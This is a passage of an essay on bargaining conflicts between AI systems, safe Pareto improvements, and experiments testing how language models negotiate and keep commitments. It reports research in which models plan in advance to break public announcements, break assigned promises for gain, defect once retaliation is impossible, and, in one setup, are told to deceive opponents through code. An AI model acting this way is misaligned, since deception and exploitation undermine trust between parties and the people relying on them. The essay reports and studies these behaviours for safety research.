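Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily undo an early choice of this kind. If a system values a particular standard of fairness for its own sake, becoming more intelligent will make it better at upholding that standard and won't give it a reason to adopt another. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a similar concern about attitudes to decision theory, and cites work by Cooper and colleagues suggesting that these don't correct themselves. An updateless agent that reflects on counterfactual mugging will approve of paying by its own standards, while an agent that considers only its present situation will approve of refusing by its own. The attitudes of the first AI systems, or of the people who built them, could therefore shape how willing much later systems are to use SPIs.

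This argument is strongest for changes that a system can't reverse or wouldn't want to reverse, such as losing the option to use SPIs. If an early system has made no binding commitments and wants to bargain more wisely, it can learn, ask for advice or leave the decision to a successor. But it might commit before doing any of these things, perhaps because it fears that a rival will commit first.

### Whether developers are better placed

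Torges doubts that even superhuman skill at bargaining would be enough to prevent such conflicts. His example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe. He argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding war, since they might still have held different beliefs or applied different standards to a deal. He adds that choosing a common standard would be another bargaining problem, which could fail in the same way.

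He thinks developers have a better chance because they know less. A developer today can't easily tell which bargaining rule will favour its future system, and may not even be sure what it wants that system to achieve. But it can be confident that a war between AI systems would be terrible. This makes the problem more like deciding which side of the road to drive on, where people care much more about agreeing than about which side they choose.

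The 60/40 game shows how much this ignorance could help. Suppose two developers must choose between a rule that will give 60 units to one of their systems and 40 to the other, and a rule that will do the reverse. Each developer has a favourite, but is only 60% sure that it will give its own system the 60. The favourite is then worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 units on average, and the other rule is worth 48. If the developers' choices otherwise work like the demands in the original game, insisting is worthwhile only when the other developer is less than 7.7% likely to insist. In the mixed equilibrium, both insist in about one in 170 negotiations, compared with one in nine when each knows which rule favours it.

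Human psychology might also help. People tend to care more about avoiding losses than about making equally large gains, and they often respond only weakly to the size of what is at stake. Torges expects both tendencies to make developers keener to prevent a catastrophe than to win a slightly larger share. Developers also may not know what the best possible deals are. He cites the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who don't know the full range of deals explore ways to help both sides, while those who do know it manoeuvre for the deal they like best.

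Developers could coordinate by training separate systems to be compatible, for example by agreeing on rewards, training environments or shared bargaining software. Or they could build one system together, through a joint project or a merger, leaving no rival systems to fight each other. Either way, they would still have to bargain over issues such as which compatible features to choose or how to divide ownership of the joint system.

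Torges compares this to the game Bach or Stravinsky. A developer that sees the other's choice in time does best to follow it, but in a close race neither is likely to see the other's choice in time. If they release a series of systems, each may tolerate incompatibility for a while in the hope that the other will adapt. Coordination looks nearly certain only when one developer is well ahead, and that developer might soon be powerful enough that its rivals' systems no longer matter much.

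Separate systems could also become compatible by luck. Two developers might notice that early versions interact badly and adjust them until they work together, or both might buy the same bargaining software because it performs well. Torges warns that even two systems produced by the same training procedure may not be compatible.

His case for developers depends on their not knowing which rules favour their own systems until they have agreed. As they learn this, their position becomes more like that of the systems themselves. This is a reason for developers to agree early, even though they will then know less about what makes two systems compatible.

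### How language models play bargaining games

Experiments with language models from different developers offer a limited test of whether capable systems converge. In the largest of the recent experiments, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made nearly 827,000 decisions (Affonso 2026, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and themselves. The other nine, which were more advanced, played against fixed strategies.

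The models behaved similarly in competitive games such as auctions, and their scores in coordination games ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. But their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Affonso concludes that capability benchmarks can't predict how cooperative a model will be.

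Newer models were not consistently more cooperative either. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A developer that adapted its system to a rival's current model could therefore find that the rival's next model behaves quite differently.

The bargaining results are more reassuring. Affonso's experiment included the Nash demand game, which resembles the 60/40 game but offers a wider choice of demands. When models played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total. Models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less. Two average demands from this range would nearly always add up to 100% or less, and most pairs would leave something unclaimed. But agents can clash in individual games even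 when their average demands are compatible. If two agents each demand 60% half the time and 40% half the time, both average 50%, but they clash in a quarter of their games.

Models also seem cautious about collisions. On Affonso's measure of risk-taking, which covers four games including two versions of Chicken, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as games, found that both agents cooperated in 77% of its Chicken cases. The prospect of catastrophe appeared to deter even models that often defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, though these models were somewhat more likely than others to defect in Chicken.

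If both agents in *GT-HarmBench* were equally likely to cooperate and chose independently, each would cooperate about 88% of the time, and both would defect in only 1.5% of cases. This is much safer than the mixed equilibrium of the 60/40 game. But when caution is widespread, an agent can gain by departing from it. In the 60/40 game, an agent that expects its opponent to back down 88% of the time can demand 60 and expect to get about 52.8, compared with 40 for the cautious choice. Developers that train their systems to win negotiations, or the systems themselves, could discover this advantage.

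On the same benchmark, there was no clear link between a model's general capability and how well the players did as a group. Models often failed to coordinate in Battle of the Sexes, another name for Bach or Stravinsky. In games where the players only had to make the same choice, they mostly picked whichever option appeared first. That works well when everyone receives the options in the same order, but it wouldn't help two systems whose developers had described the same dispute differently.

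A model can understand its opponent and still respond badly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models played the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky but did not make proper use of their predictions about the other player. The researchers tried to fix this by having the model predict its opponent's next move before choosing its own. The models in such studies are now old, but the problem is relevant to the optimists' case, which needs agents both to understand each other's commitments and to act well on that understanding.

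Models also cooperate for different reasons. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 56% of the time in the last round. Cooperation that depends on future rounds offers little protection in the case that worried Kokotajlo, a dispute that may leave no future rounds.

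### Promises and programs

These games don't let players make binding commitments, but other experiments come closer to doing so. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models plan privately, make a public announcement and then act. The models played six games for ten rounds, sometimes with copies of themselves and sometimes with other models.

When a model acted against its announcement, it had usually planned to do so before making it. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of broken announcements were planned in this way. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another.

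The models also disagreed about whether announcements were binding. Their payoffs diverged from the first round, and the gaps remained through all ten. Disagreement about what an announcement means is a new way for commitments to go wrong. If A announces a final demand of 60 but B takes it for an opening position, B may hold out for 60 itself, expecting A to come down.

Another experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), examines promises that models didn't choose. The researchers assign each model a public announcement in one of six single-round games, show it the others' announcements, and record whether it keeps to its own. According to the paper, frontier models readily break these promises when doing so benefits them. Since there is no penalty for breaking them, this is little evidence of whether a model would honour a commitment that it had chosen and built into a successor. It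 does suggest that models can't rely on each other's word alone, which makes verification more important.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) is the most direct test of verification. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they replaced every meaningful name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to judge.

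That was good for 2025, but an error in every eighth program would matter in the 60/40 game. If a graduated successor fails to recognise a firm opponent, it asks for 50 against an opponent committed to 60, and they fight. The graduated policy already starts fights with 20% of firm opponents on purpose, and failing to recognise one in eight would raise the total chance of a fight to 30%. Newer models may read code much better, but a rival might also write code that is hard to read, and the strategies in this test were not designed to mislead.

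The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that received each other's code before playing. Some copies aimed only to earn as much as possible, some were also told to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and some were told to deceive when it helped. Each copy could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own over ten rounds of programming. The copies told to deceive tried hardest to exploit others, but didn't do much better than their opponents.

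The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, when the agents had past results to go on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that cooperated when the opponent did. Two AI systems in a single decisive dispute would have no past results to go on, so they would have to depend on reading each other's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the results to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, agents that aimed only for high payoffs took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, so where the population ends up depends on where it starts. This illustrates on a small scale DiGiovanni's point that successful agents don't necessarily converge on the same policy. However, both games have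 an obvious way to cooperate, and neither is a bargaining problem.

### Testing for rare failures

A small experiment can easily miss a rare conflict. In Affonso's experiment, each pair of the 16 cheaper models played each game five times, while the advanced models played each fixed strategy only once. A pair that clashes 45% of the time still has a one in 20 chance of getting through five independent trials without a clash. A tester would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a clash that happens once in a thousand disputes. Experiments of this size can compare common tendencies but can't show that a catastrophic outcome is rare enough to accept.

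More trials wouldn't fix every problem with these experiments. Models in these games play for points, know the payoffs exactly and lose nothing real in a collision. They usually can't design a successor, hide their preparations or decide when to commit. A model might also recognise a textbook game and repeat what people have written about it. Affonso lists natural-language negotiation with real economic stakes among the things still to test.

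According to its April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test models for more specific mistakes. It will check whether they recommend irreversible commitments that rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether they overlook SPIs that would clearly help. It will also check whether models can recognise an SPI when given material that defines SPIs. The Center also wants to identify models that reject an SPI because they misunderstand the other side's incentives, or that treat disputed questions about SPIs as settled.

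One of the Center's planned tests closely matches the worry about early commitments. It will give a model a high-stakes decision, with enough time and the tools to investigate, and check whether the model learns about SPIs and similar options before committing. The researchers intend to start with simple conversations, move on to negotiations in which models delegate to subagents, and then use richer simulations such as *Welfare Diplomacy*, a version of the board game Diplomacy. They will also test whether simply giving a model good material on SPIs improves its behaviour.

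The Center reports, as an anecdotal finding, that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, although they help with some tasks. It is developing a benchmark of research tasks to measure this properly. One task is to find where a complex document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", and another is to find and repair errors in theoretical claims. The finding dates from April 2026, so it may not apply to newer models, and difficulty with a specialised theory doesn't show that a model would bargain badly. Still, it is a reason not to assume that general progress will automatically produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain.

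The Center thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how well evidence from current models will apply to later ones. If the tests reveal little, it plans to put more effort into theory and into preparing to use AI systems as research assistants.
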